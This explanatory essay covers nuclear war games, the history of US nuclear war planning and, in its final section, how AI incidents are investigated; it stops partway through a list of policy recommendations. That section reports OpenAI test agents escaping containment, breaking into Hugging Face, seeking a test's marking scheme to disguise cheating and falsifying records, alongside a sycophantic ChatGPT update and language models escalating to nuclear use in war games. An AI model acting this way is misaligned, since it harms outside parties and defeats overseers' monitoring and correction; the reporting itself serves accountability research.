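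War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* reconstructs how the game escalated. When Soviet-led forces began to break through in Europe, Weinberger ordered a limited attack with low-yield nuclear artillery, and the Soviet team replied in kind. The front stabilised, but both sides went on to use larger weapons. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, and neither believed the other. The game ended in a general nuclear war that killed half a billion people.

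The game's design contributed to this outcome. The American team followed NATO doctrine, which moved from direct defence to deliberate escalation and then to a general nuclear attack. The game gave a useful warning of where that doctrine could lead if leaders kept to it, but it did not show whether real leaders would have stopped escalating. American officials and analysts played the Soviet team, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Their response showed that one group of Americans could badly misread another's signals, but not how Soviet leaders would have reacted.

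The game's influence on policy is uncertain. Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, says that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards rejected several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) also credits the game with helping to weaken the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. But the Pentagon has released the official report only in heavily redacted form, without its findings. The main accounts come from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game. Both men were well placed to know its effects, but they also had reason to think it important.

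Ronald Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and after the game NATO kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. Proud Prophet may have changed Weinberger's mind or strengthened doubts he and others already had. Planning documents from before and after the game would be much better evidence of its effect than the participants' memories.

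### Lower-yield weapons in SIGNAL

Some strategists think that small nuclear weapons help to prevent war, because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to use them. Others fear that leaders will be too willing to use them. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) tested these views in *Evidence of the unthinkable* with an online game called SIGNAL. Three players each run an imaginary country for up to five rounds, and score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. Two of the three countries have nuclear weapons.

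In 209 games, those two players had only high-yield weapons, which each destroyed six spaces on the map. In another 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroyed one space and a weapon that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Reddie and Goldblum's estimates imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games in both groups. There were too few games to rule out that the additional weapons lowered this share by about 8 percentage points or raised it by about 9.

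Players may have attacked in the final round because nobody could retaliate. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded that round, the shares were about 61 per cent without the smaller weapons and 66 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They also gave 208 people a survey with similar choices, and here having smaller weapons seemed to make people more likely to recommend a nuclear attack. About 33 per cent of respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended using them, while about 64 per cent of those who also had smaller weapons recommended some kind of nuclear attack. But respondents could select as many options as they liked, and those with smaller weapons had more nuclear options to select. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's first choice, the shares were about 9 and 15 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

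Reddie and Goldblum find limited support for the view that smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely, and nearly all of it comes from the survey. The game's result is hard to interpret because the players, some of whom came from a website that pays people for small tasks, used nuclear weapons in most games anyway. If they felt little reluctance to begin with, smaller weapons could hardly have changed their behavior by reducing it.

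The SIGNAL team had anticipated part of this objection. *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020) argues that players need not behave as they would in real life, because the aim is to see how behaviour changes between two versions of a game. That reasoning works for identifying what caused a change inside the game. To apply the result to a president, researchers must also assume that a new weapon would affect a president and a paid volunteer in much the same way.

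### Cyber weapons and nuclear escalation

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied what happens when a country can disable its enemy's nuclear command system with a cyberattack. They ran a three-hour game with 580 players in 115 teams at places including the Naval War College, Stanford and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour takes over a border region. In the second it invades and considers a nuclear first strike.

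The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command system for a time. They told some teams that the neighbour could do the same to them.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
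| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Teams that feared losing control of their arsenal mostly became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many scholars had predicted that a government in this position would strike first. The cyber weapon seems to have been more dangerous than this fear of losing control. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 included a cyberattack. Nineteen combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes.

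The percentages suggest that only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. The gap between teams with and without the cyber weapon is less likely to be chance. If the weapon made no difference and half the teams had it, the probability that all nine nuclear users had it would be less than 1 in 500.

Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. That is only partly fair to the players, because they were told in their briefing that the cyber weapon had a high probability of success. Better evidence of overconfidence is that over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon still planned a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command.

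The game had no live opponent, and no umpire told the teams what their plans had led to. This made the teams easy to compare, but the researchers saw only opening moves, not escalation. Proud Prophet had weeks of action and reaction, but there was nothing to compare them with.

### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and MIT simulated a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 15 live games. Three of the games ended in general nuclear war, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024). Five ended in a phased Chinese withdrawal, according to the text of the CSIS report posted on The Republic of Agora (2024).

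Three in 15 runs is 20 per cent, but with so few runs the long-run share could be from about 4 to 48 per cent. Hundreds more runs would narrow that range but would not show how likely a nuclear war over Taiwan is, because the players acted as operational commanders and the designers deliberately minimised political factors to study the military ones. According to the report, the study did not address how likely nuclear use was.

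The study also concluded that American diplomacy mattered much more than nuclear brinkmanship. The games partly tested this, since players could recommend negotiated settlements. But because the games minimised politics, they were better at showing how nuclear threats can fail than at showing that diplomacy would succeed.

### Language models as players

Researchers can run far more games with AI systems than with human players. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play nuclear crises against each other. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Rautenbach notes that earlier researchers had also found language models prone to escalate.

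Panda and Reddie argue that these games provide data about language models, not people. They suspect that the training text partly explains how the models play. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the training text. Strategists have also written relatively little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes.

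This explanation is plausible but untested. Payne suggests another, that models learn to escalate when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. A third is that the models may treat the crisis as a game to win. Human players did much the same in SIGNAL, so a readiness to launch in an abstract contest isn't unique to machines. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing a model before and after it is trained on ratings, adding texts about restraint to its training data, or changing how the game describes victory.

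Researchers have to give models and people the same war game to learn whether models can stand in for people. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions, and were sometimes more aggressive. An article in War on the Rocks calls for calibrating AI players in this way. Even a close match would show only that models can stand in for human players in the kind of crisis tested, and it is uncertain how closely human players resemble real leaders.

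The results matter more directly if armed forces use such models as advisers, because then the models' behaviour is part of the risk. Panda and Reddie think it is safer to use the models to write scenarios, help umpires and analyse transcripts, while people still make the decisions.

### What a game can show

The share of games that go nuclear varies enormously.

| Game | Nuclear use |
|---|---|
| RAND's mathematicians | Several times |
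| RAND's social scientists | None in 4 rounds |
| Games studied by Pauly | 2 of 26 |
| Proud Prophet | 1 of 1 |
| SIGNAL | About 73% of 425 games |
| Cyber game, second scenario | 9% of teams |
| Taiwan series | 3 of 15 ended in general nuclear war |
| Payne's language models | 95% of games |

These figures depend so much on the players, the rules and the starting crisis that none of them can serve as an estimate of the real risk. There is also no simple way to correct them, because players may be reckless knowing that nobody will die, but they may also be calmer than leaders whose cities are under attack.

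Designers and sponsors can influence the results too. Goldblum and Reddie warn that umpires can push a game towards the conclusion a sponsor wants, for instance to justify a weapons programme. Even if the games are run honestly, a sponsor can mislead by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a new weapon makes no difference, and each game has an even chance of making it look good. If the sponsor runs ten games, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the weapon will look good in at least three, and the sponsor can publish only those.

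Defenders of war games reply that the games are meant to reveal options and reasoning, not probabilities. Panda and Reddie think the value of a game, especially one played only once or twice, lies as much in how and why players decide as in what they decide. A single run can be enough for this. One team in the cyber game planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked its command system, even without a nuclear attack. A planner who had never thought of that can now ask whether a real enemy has given such an order, which does not depend on how many other teams had the same idea.

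This is a good defence of exploratory games, but not of every use of war games. Anyone who cites a game as evidence that a weapon or doctrine makes nuclear war less likely is making a claim about probabilities, and needs repeated games with a comparison group. Researchers could also simulate conventional crises, which are common enough for them to check the results against real cases. A game that matched those cases might still be wrong about nuclear war, if leaders behave differently when their whole country could be destroyed within hours.

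## US nuclear war planning since 1960

American officers have kept a detailed plan for nuclear war ready since 1960. Like the designers of war games, they have never been able to compare their work with a real nuclear war. Several presidents and defence secretaries thought the plan too destructive or too rigid and asked for changes. For about thirty years the planners changed it much less than these leaders wanted, partly because hardly anyone outside the planning staff checked their work.

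### From presidential guidance to a target list

The president begins the planning process by signing guidance on what nuclear weapons are for. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) describes the later steps as they stood around 2000. The secretary of defense turns the guidance into a policy on attack options and types of target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, then add damage requirements in a document of about 250 pages. Planners near Omaha, Nebraska, choose targets from an intelligence database of at least 150,000 sites worldwide. They group neighbouring sites around aimpoints, assign weapons to each aimpoint and time the strikes so that the weapons do not destroy one another. All this traditionally took 14 to 18 months.

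Each step leaves choices to the people who carry out the next one. A president can ask for a limited attack without saying how many weapons that means. A former deputy director of the planning staff wrote that it is "in the implementation that the true strategy evolves". According to Eden's *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (2020), the planners also wrote their own translation of their instructions, known as the Blue Book, and for many years their superiors did not know it existed.

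The planners test the finished plan in simulations. In an example from Eden, they want to destroy 90% of large industrial buildings but destroy only 70% in the simulation. They then add warheads, switch to a different type of warhead or move the aimpoints. This gives them regular feedback, but all of it comes from a model. If the model is wrong about what a nuclear weapon does, both the plan and the test will contain the same mistake.

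### One massive strike

Before 1960 the armed services made separate nuclear plans and often aimed at the same targets. President Eisenhower said he would not leave his successor with this "monstrosity". His administration had a new joint staff write a single plan under General Thomas Power, who also led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force. Most of the staff were SAC officers using SAC's methods. In a few months they produced the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, for fiscal year 1962.

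The staff coordinated the forces by planning to launch all of them. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified official histories to show that the plan had 1,043 aimpoints, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. It had 16 options, but these differed in preparation time. The first option was to launch the forces already on alert at once, and the last was to launch all forces after 28 hours. McKinzie and colleagues put the expected deaths at 360 to 525 million.

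Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha in November 1960. Kistiakowsky's report on the number of targets and the duplicated strikes horrified the president, but the Joint Chiefs approved the plan the next month, and Eisenhower left office in January. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific complained that the plan would cause too much destruction. The radiation would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own limits. General Power was unimpressed and wanted to continue under the existing guidance.

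### How a damage rule creates a need for weapons

Much of the excess came from rules about how certain the planners had to be of destroying each target. If each weapon has the same chance p of destroying a target, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, then:

chance that n weapons destroy the target = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one weapon has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the target, two have a 91 per cent chance and three have a 97.3 per cent chance.

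| Required chance of destruction | Weapons per target | Weapons for 1,000 targets | Targets destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 90% | 2 | 2,000 | 910 |
| 95% | 3 | 3,000 | 973 |

The first thousand weapons destroy 700 targets, and the third thousand destroy only 63 more. The figure of 63 is optimistic, because weapons aimed at the same target often fail for the same reason. If the target has moved, for example, all three weapons aimed at it will miss.

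In June 1964 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs circulated a study by their staff that questioned these rules (Taylor 1964, *Review of the SIOP Guidance*). The guidance set a goal of 90 per cent for most targets and a limit of 95 per cent for all but those of the highest priority. The National Security Archive (2018) interprets this as a 95 per cent requirement for the top targets. The staff thought that reaching 95 per cent might not be "consistent with economical weight of effort", but they recommended only more specific instructions, not a lower figure.

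Other changes increased the number of weapons the rules required. Missiles turned out to be less reliable than the officials who wrote the guidance had assumed. If p is 0.6 in the example above, meeting a 95 per cent requirement takes four weapons per target. American intelligence also kept finding more Soviet nuclear sites, which planners added to the list.

For cities, the guidance used a different measure, significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. This was a proxy for destroying a society. The staff found that killing 30 per cent of China's population would take an "exorbitant" effort, because 84 per cent of Chinese people lived in the countryside. They then considered a lower standard of 30 per cent of the urban population and half the floor space in 30 cities. The existing plan already came close to this, and the staff concluded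 that it would leave China no longer "a viable nation". They had no way to test how much damage would make a country unviable, so they could choose a standard that the plan already nearly met.

### What McNamara asked for

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wanted the option to spare enemy cities at the start of a nuclear war and keep weapons in reserve to threaten them later. He hoped this would give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American cities. The planners responded with SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962 and had five options. Three were retaliatory, and two were preemptive strikes to be launched on warning that a Soviet attack was imminent. The president could also exclude some countries from the attack.

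The new options still called for enormous attacks, and planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. American officials estimated in 1962 that an attack on both military targets and cities would kill 70 million Soviet people. An attack on military targets alone would kill 55 million if the weapons exploded at ground level, so Soviet leaders could hardly have recognised it as restraint.

SAC's historians objected that nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would accept McNamara's reasoning, and that the communications he needed to control a selective attack would probably not survive. These are good reasons not to rely on a limited war, but they don't explain why the plan needed 80 weapons for Moscow. McNamara later said that he and the president could have scaled down the attack during a crisis, but he conceded that he never changed the plan to include realistic alternatives.

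### Nixon and Kissinger's search for limited options

Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, heard their first briefing on the plan in January 1969, a week after Nixon took office. They thought no enemy would believe a threat to carry it out, and Kissinger began asking for smaller attack options. According to *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005), the Joint Chiefs replied that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. When Kissinger visited SAC's headquarters in 1970, officers deliberately kept parts of the plan from him.

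By 1971 the five options were these:

| Option | Weapons | Sites attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive, nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive, all military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive, military forces and cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory, all military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory, military forces and cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Even the smallest options used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. Adding cities to the preemptive attack took only 700 more weapons, so most of the weapons were for military targets, mainly nuclear forces. Around the same time, a White House committee concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force or significantly limit damage to the United States. A general had already told President Kennedy in 1963 that there was "no way, no matter what we do, to avoid unacceptable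 damage", but planners kept the preemptive options after both warnings.

In 1972 a Pentagon panel under John Foster, the department's head of research, proposed selective and limited attacks alongside the large ones. In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which ordered a wide range of limited options. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, issued detailed instructions that April. They were specific about large attacks, for which the required chance of damage could still be 90 per cent or more, but described limited ones only in general terms. The resulting plan took effect in early 1976, seven years after Kissinger's first request. According to Burr, limited options became usable in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

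The delay came partly from obstruction and partly from some officials' serious doubts about limited nuclear war. SAC's commander doubted that Soviet leaders would see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. The CIA director, William Colby, warned that the Soviet Union could escalate through a misunderstanding. Kissinger thought Soviet leaders would look for excuses not to escalate. Neither view had any direct evidence behind it. The nearest thing to a test came in war games such as Proud Prophet, where a limited attack led to general war.

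### Carter's directive

In Presidential Directive 59, signed in July 1980, President Carter asked for plans that leaders could adjust during a war and that put more emphasis on targeting military forces and command posts. His administration had already given less priority to destroying the industries the Soviet Union would need to recover. But Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, writes that planners drew up the SIOP without reference to the orders of Carter and his successor, Ronald Reagan, on limited options and sparing cities. The planners worked in Nebraska, far from the officials who wrote the guidance, and no civilian checked the finished plan against that guidance. Pentagon civilians gained some control over the planning only in the mid-1980s.

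Records that would show how far planners departed from their orders are still secret. McKinzie and colleagues write that the 1980s plans did include Reagan's demands to attack Soviet leaders and keep weapons in reserve for a long war. If both accounts are right, planners were more willing to follow guidance that added targets than guidance that held weapons back.

### The review of 1989–91

Officials finally examined the targets in detail as the Cold War ended. The plan then had about 8,500 targets in the Soviet bloc and 12,000 weapons to attack them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*. A small team of senior Pentagon civilians spent two years on the review and removed over 1,000 targets, perhaps more than 2,000. A former senior military official said military leaders had asked for the review because American nuclear forces had "grown almost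 mindlessly". By this account, pressure for restraint came from officers as well as civilians.

About 1,000 of the targets removed were in Eastern Europe, whose governments were no longer enemies, so political change explains at least half the cuts if the total was around 2,000. But the team also removed unmanned command posts and reserve airstrips that had always been dubious targets, and changed rules that had assigned four or more weapons to some sites. In the example above, a fourth weapon raises the chance of destruction only from 97.3 to 99.2 per cent. Officials could have found these faults years earlier by examining the list.

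McKinzie and colleagues estimate that a broader list of potential targets shrank from 12,500 at the end of the Cold War to about 2,500 by 2001. During this period, Pentagon planners told President Clinton's administration that they could not carry out the existing guidance with 2,500 warheads. The administration changed the guidance, and the lower number became acceptable. Even if the planners' arithmetic was right, it showed only how many weapons the guidance required, not how many were needed to deter Russia.

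### Why planners left out fire

A large nuclear explosion starts fires across a wide area that can merge into a firestorm. American planners nevertheless calculated damage from blast alone. The National Security Archive quotes a "very conservative estimate" by Stanford scholar Lynn Eden that firestorms double the damage. According to a passage quoted in *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates* (2018), fire from most strategic weapons would reach two to five times as far as blast, and so cover 4 to 25 times the area. These estimates vary widely, so the size of the effect is far from settled.

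Leaving out fire damage affected both the expected deaths and the number of weapons required. If counting fire raised one weapon's chance of destroying a factory from 0.7 to 0.9, planners who required a 90 per cent chance would need one weapon instead of two. Counting fire would make little difference for an underground missile silo.

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Eden traces the omission to the years before the Second World War, when American air planners focused on precision bombing. They wanted to destroy particular buildings, so they studied the blast needed to do it. They kept studying blast after the war and became good at predicting it. Fire seemed too unpredictable to include, partly because they had put much less work into predicting it.

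In his review, the physicist Zimmerman (2005) accuses Eden of imagining a conspiracy. He says planners left out fire damage because nobody could reliably calculate the damage from mass fires until the 1980s, and because of bureaucratic inertia. He also objects that her opening example is a ground explosion, which reduces the reach of the blast, whereas a planner would normally choose an explosion in the air. That is a fair criticism of how she compares blast and fire, but he agrees that the largest weapons do most of their damage by fire. His explanation for the omission is also closer to hers than he suggests. The lack of a method could explain it until the 1980s, but inertia better explains why planners came close to including fire in the early 1990s and then did not.

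Secrecy prevented outsiders from noticing that the plan left out what was known about fire, but it can't explain why planners overlooked fire to begin with. The physicist Hans Bethe compared the effects of small and very large bombs in *Scientific American* in 1950, and soon afterwards RAND analysts told senior officials to expect a firestorm up to four miles from a five-megaton explosion.

The armed services also had an interest in underestimating damage, because low estimates made it seem that they needed more weapons. Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff in 1961–63, said that overkill built up SAC's prestige and budget. He came from a rival service but had seen the planning from inside. This motive could help explain why SAC did not hurry to correct the omission, but it does not explain why air planners concentrated on blast before nuclear weapons existed.

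Planners said their plans were mainly meant to deter an attack. Deterrence could explain why they wanted a large plan, but not why they left out fire, which would have made the threat more frightening. A better defence is that they wanted to be sure of destroying each target, so they counted only the effects they could predict. That is a cautious way to guarantee destruction, but it is reckless if a president relies on the same figures to judge how many people an attack would kill. Eden's account best explains how the omission began, and secrecy and service interests help explain why it lasted.

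### Planning from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, President Biden approved new guidance on the use of nuclear weapons. An unclassified report to Congress that November said the United States must be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. Under the old kind of damage rule, a second large opponent quickly raises the number of weapons needed. If China built 300 missile silos, assigning two warheads to each would require 600 more warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, so the additional 600 would equal over a third of that limit.

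In 2025 the National Academies published a study that Congress had ordered on how nuclear war would affect the environment. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and damage harvests far from the fighting. The study found large uncertainties throughout this chain of effects, beginning with how much material would burn. Better research on fire would therefore improve estimates of harm in the target area and in the rest of the world.

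New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their strategic nuclear forces for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The two governments were not discussing such an agreement by then.

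That August the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, was drafting a strategy to give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for regional war. *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed the news from NBC and noted that Colby had argued for more than a decade that the US should prepare to fight a limited nuclear war. In October, Raw Story's *Panic as Pentagon quietly moves to expand Trump's 'nuclear options'* (2026) reported that Colby had openly confirmed the work.

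According to an article from a Russian state news agency, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in November that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Such statements are weak evidence about war plans. Reagan made the same statement in 1982, while his administration's guidance required American forces to "prevail" if deterrence failed.

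Colby's case for more options resembles Kissinger's, since both feared that a president who could order only very large attacks could not make a believable threat. The doubts officials raised in 1973 still apply. More options might make a threat more believable, but they can't ensure that an enemy would treat a small nuclear attack as limited.

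## Investigating AI incidents: what post-mortems have and have not delivered

AI companies get more outside scrutiny than the planners of nuclear war did, because customers and other firms notice some of the AI companies' failures. The companies have begun to publish post-mortems, which are formal inquiries into what happened in a failure and why. Those published so far explain technical faults quite well but contain much less about why people at the companies missed or dismissed warnings, and outsiders have had little power to find out.

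### How air accident investigators work

People who want better investigations of AI incidents often point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB determines the probable causes and recommends ways to prevent more accidents (*Annual Report to Congress 2025*). An airline can't decline an investigation or choose what it covers. Investigators can compel evidence, and the airline has to preserve wreckage and records. The law keeps the board's reports, but not the facts its investigators collect, out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses somewhat less reason to hold back. Like scheduled reviews of central bank forecasts, the board's investigations cover more than the famous failures.

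The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes its findings but cannot order anyone to act on them. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). Eighteen months after the collision, it was still asking Congress to reconcile rival House and Senate safety bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

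### Two company post-mortems from 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed too readily), then withdrew it within days. In a post-mortem that May, the company admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update because automated tests and a trial with users had gone well. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. Such ratings are an imperfect measure of helpfulness because people sometimes approve of flattery. The company promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let bad behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good.

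Anthropic's post-mortem of September 2025 dealt with complaints that its Claude models had got worse. It identified three faults in the systems that run the models, and these faults overlapped in August and early September. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the faults. The company corrected the faults and promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems customers use.

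Both companies were candid about their technical mistakes, but no outsider checked either account. Anthropic denied, for example, that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand, and readers had to take its word for that. The lack of outside checks mattered less here because customers could soon tell whether the answers had improved, but they have no such way to tell whether a company has fixed how it supervises unreleased models.

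### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later.

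OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and published a 37-page report on 26 August. It also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own 91-page report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed records of about 1,300 agents.

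The investigators found that the agents behind the attack could already produce the answers to the test, and mainly wanted to learn how it was marked so that they could disguise their cheating. This corrected the usual explanation, suggested in early accounts, that the agents had been trying to steal the answers.

But OpenAI had agreed to only seven questions, including one it had added about whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The inquiries into Iraq's weapons had similar limits.

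| What an investigation needs | NTSB | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A public agency with a legal duty to investigate | Unpaid outsiders, there at OpenAI's invitation |
| Access | Can compel evidence | Data and staff that OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Preserved records | Operators must keep them | Nearly complete, but agents had falsified small parts |
| Protection for candour | Reports stay out of damages suits | No comparable rule |
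| Published findings | Yes | Yes, after OpenAI had removed some details |
| Follow-up | Presses for action but can't order it | Outside the agreed scope |

METR had described a fuller investigation a few weeks earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders should be able to run the models involved and search the training data, and that the work could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, outsiders could not run the main model because the company had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

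The team of three also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Cotra says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but has no way to confirm this.

Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their openness makes the report more believable on the questions it covers, but the pressure they describe is a good argument against relying on companies to invite investigators.

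### What OpenAI knew before the breach

The biggest gap concerns OpenAI's managers. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct what the company knew. On 26 May, an internal team noticed forbidden behaviour by an agent. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A more serious alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, a few days before the breach.

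OpenAI's explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is that the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand the significance of what others had seen in May. The company was still reviewing how this had happened. The 9/11 Commission, which traced a similar failure to share information, could use subpoenas to find out who had known what, a power METR lacked. The remedies OpenAI described include better isolation of test systems and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, but no outside investigator has reported on whether they work.

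Nguyen and colleagues think that calling the agents "rogue" helps the company, because it draws attention away from people's decisions. They are right that an investigation should cover those decisions, but it also needs to explain the agents' behaviour, since a company that only improves its security may go on training models that look for ways around it.

Several official inquiries could now go further. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida are investigating the incident. Some of these bodies can demand documents, but prosecutors and consumer regulators mainly look for broken laws, and a company that may face them in court has good reason to volunteer little. Employees may also be reluctant to speak up after OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about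 its internal processes, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

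*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why reporting the July breach may not have been mandatory. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of an incident that covers four kinds. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The July breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

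The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, but it must meet three conditions. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to satisfy.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later reported that they had, which strengthens the case that the incident met the first condition, but its report came out 16 days after Snow's answer. As Arnold and Llerena argue, it makes little sense for a duty to report to depend on facts that only an investigation can establish. Even a company that must report has to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

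California lawmakers had chosen a narrow rule. San Francisco Public Press reports that they weakened a provision on hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they also tried to satisfy opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow rule by saying that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but not to set it so high that a break-in at another company falls below it.

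The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. It requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI notified the EU about the July incident, but it may have done so out of caution rather than because the law required it. The EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

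### GovAI's seven recommendations

Those last two gaps come from GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
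4. make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it
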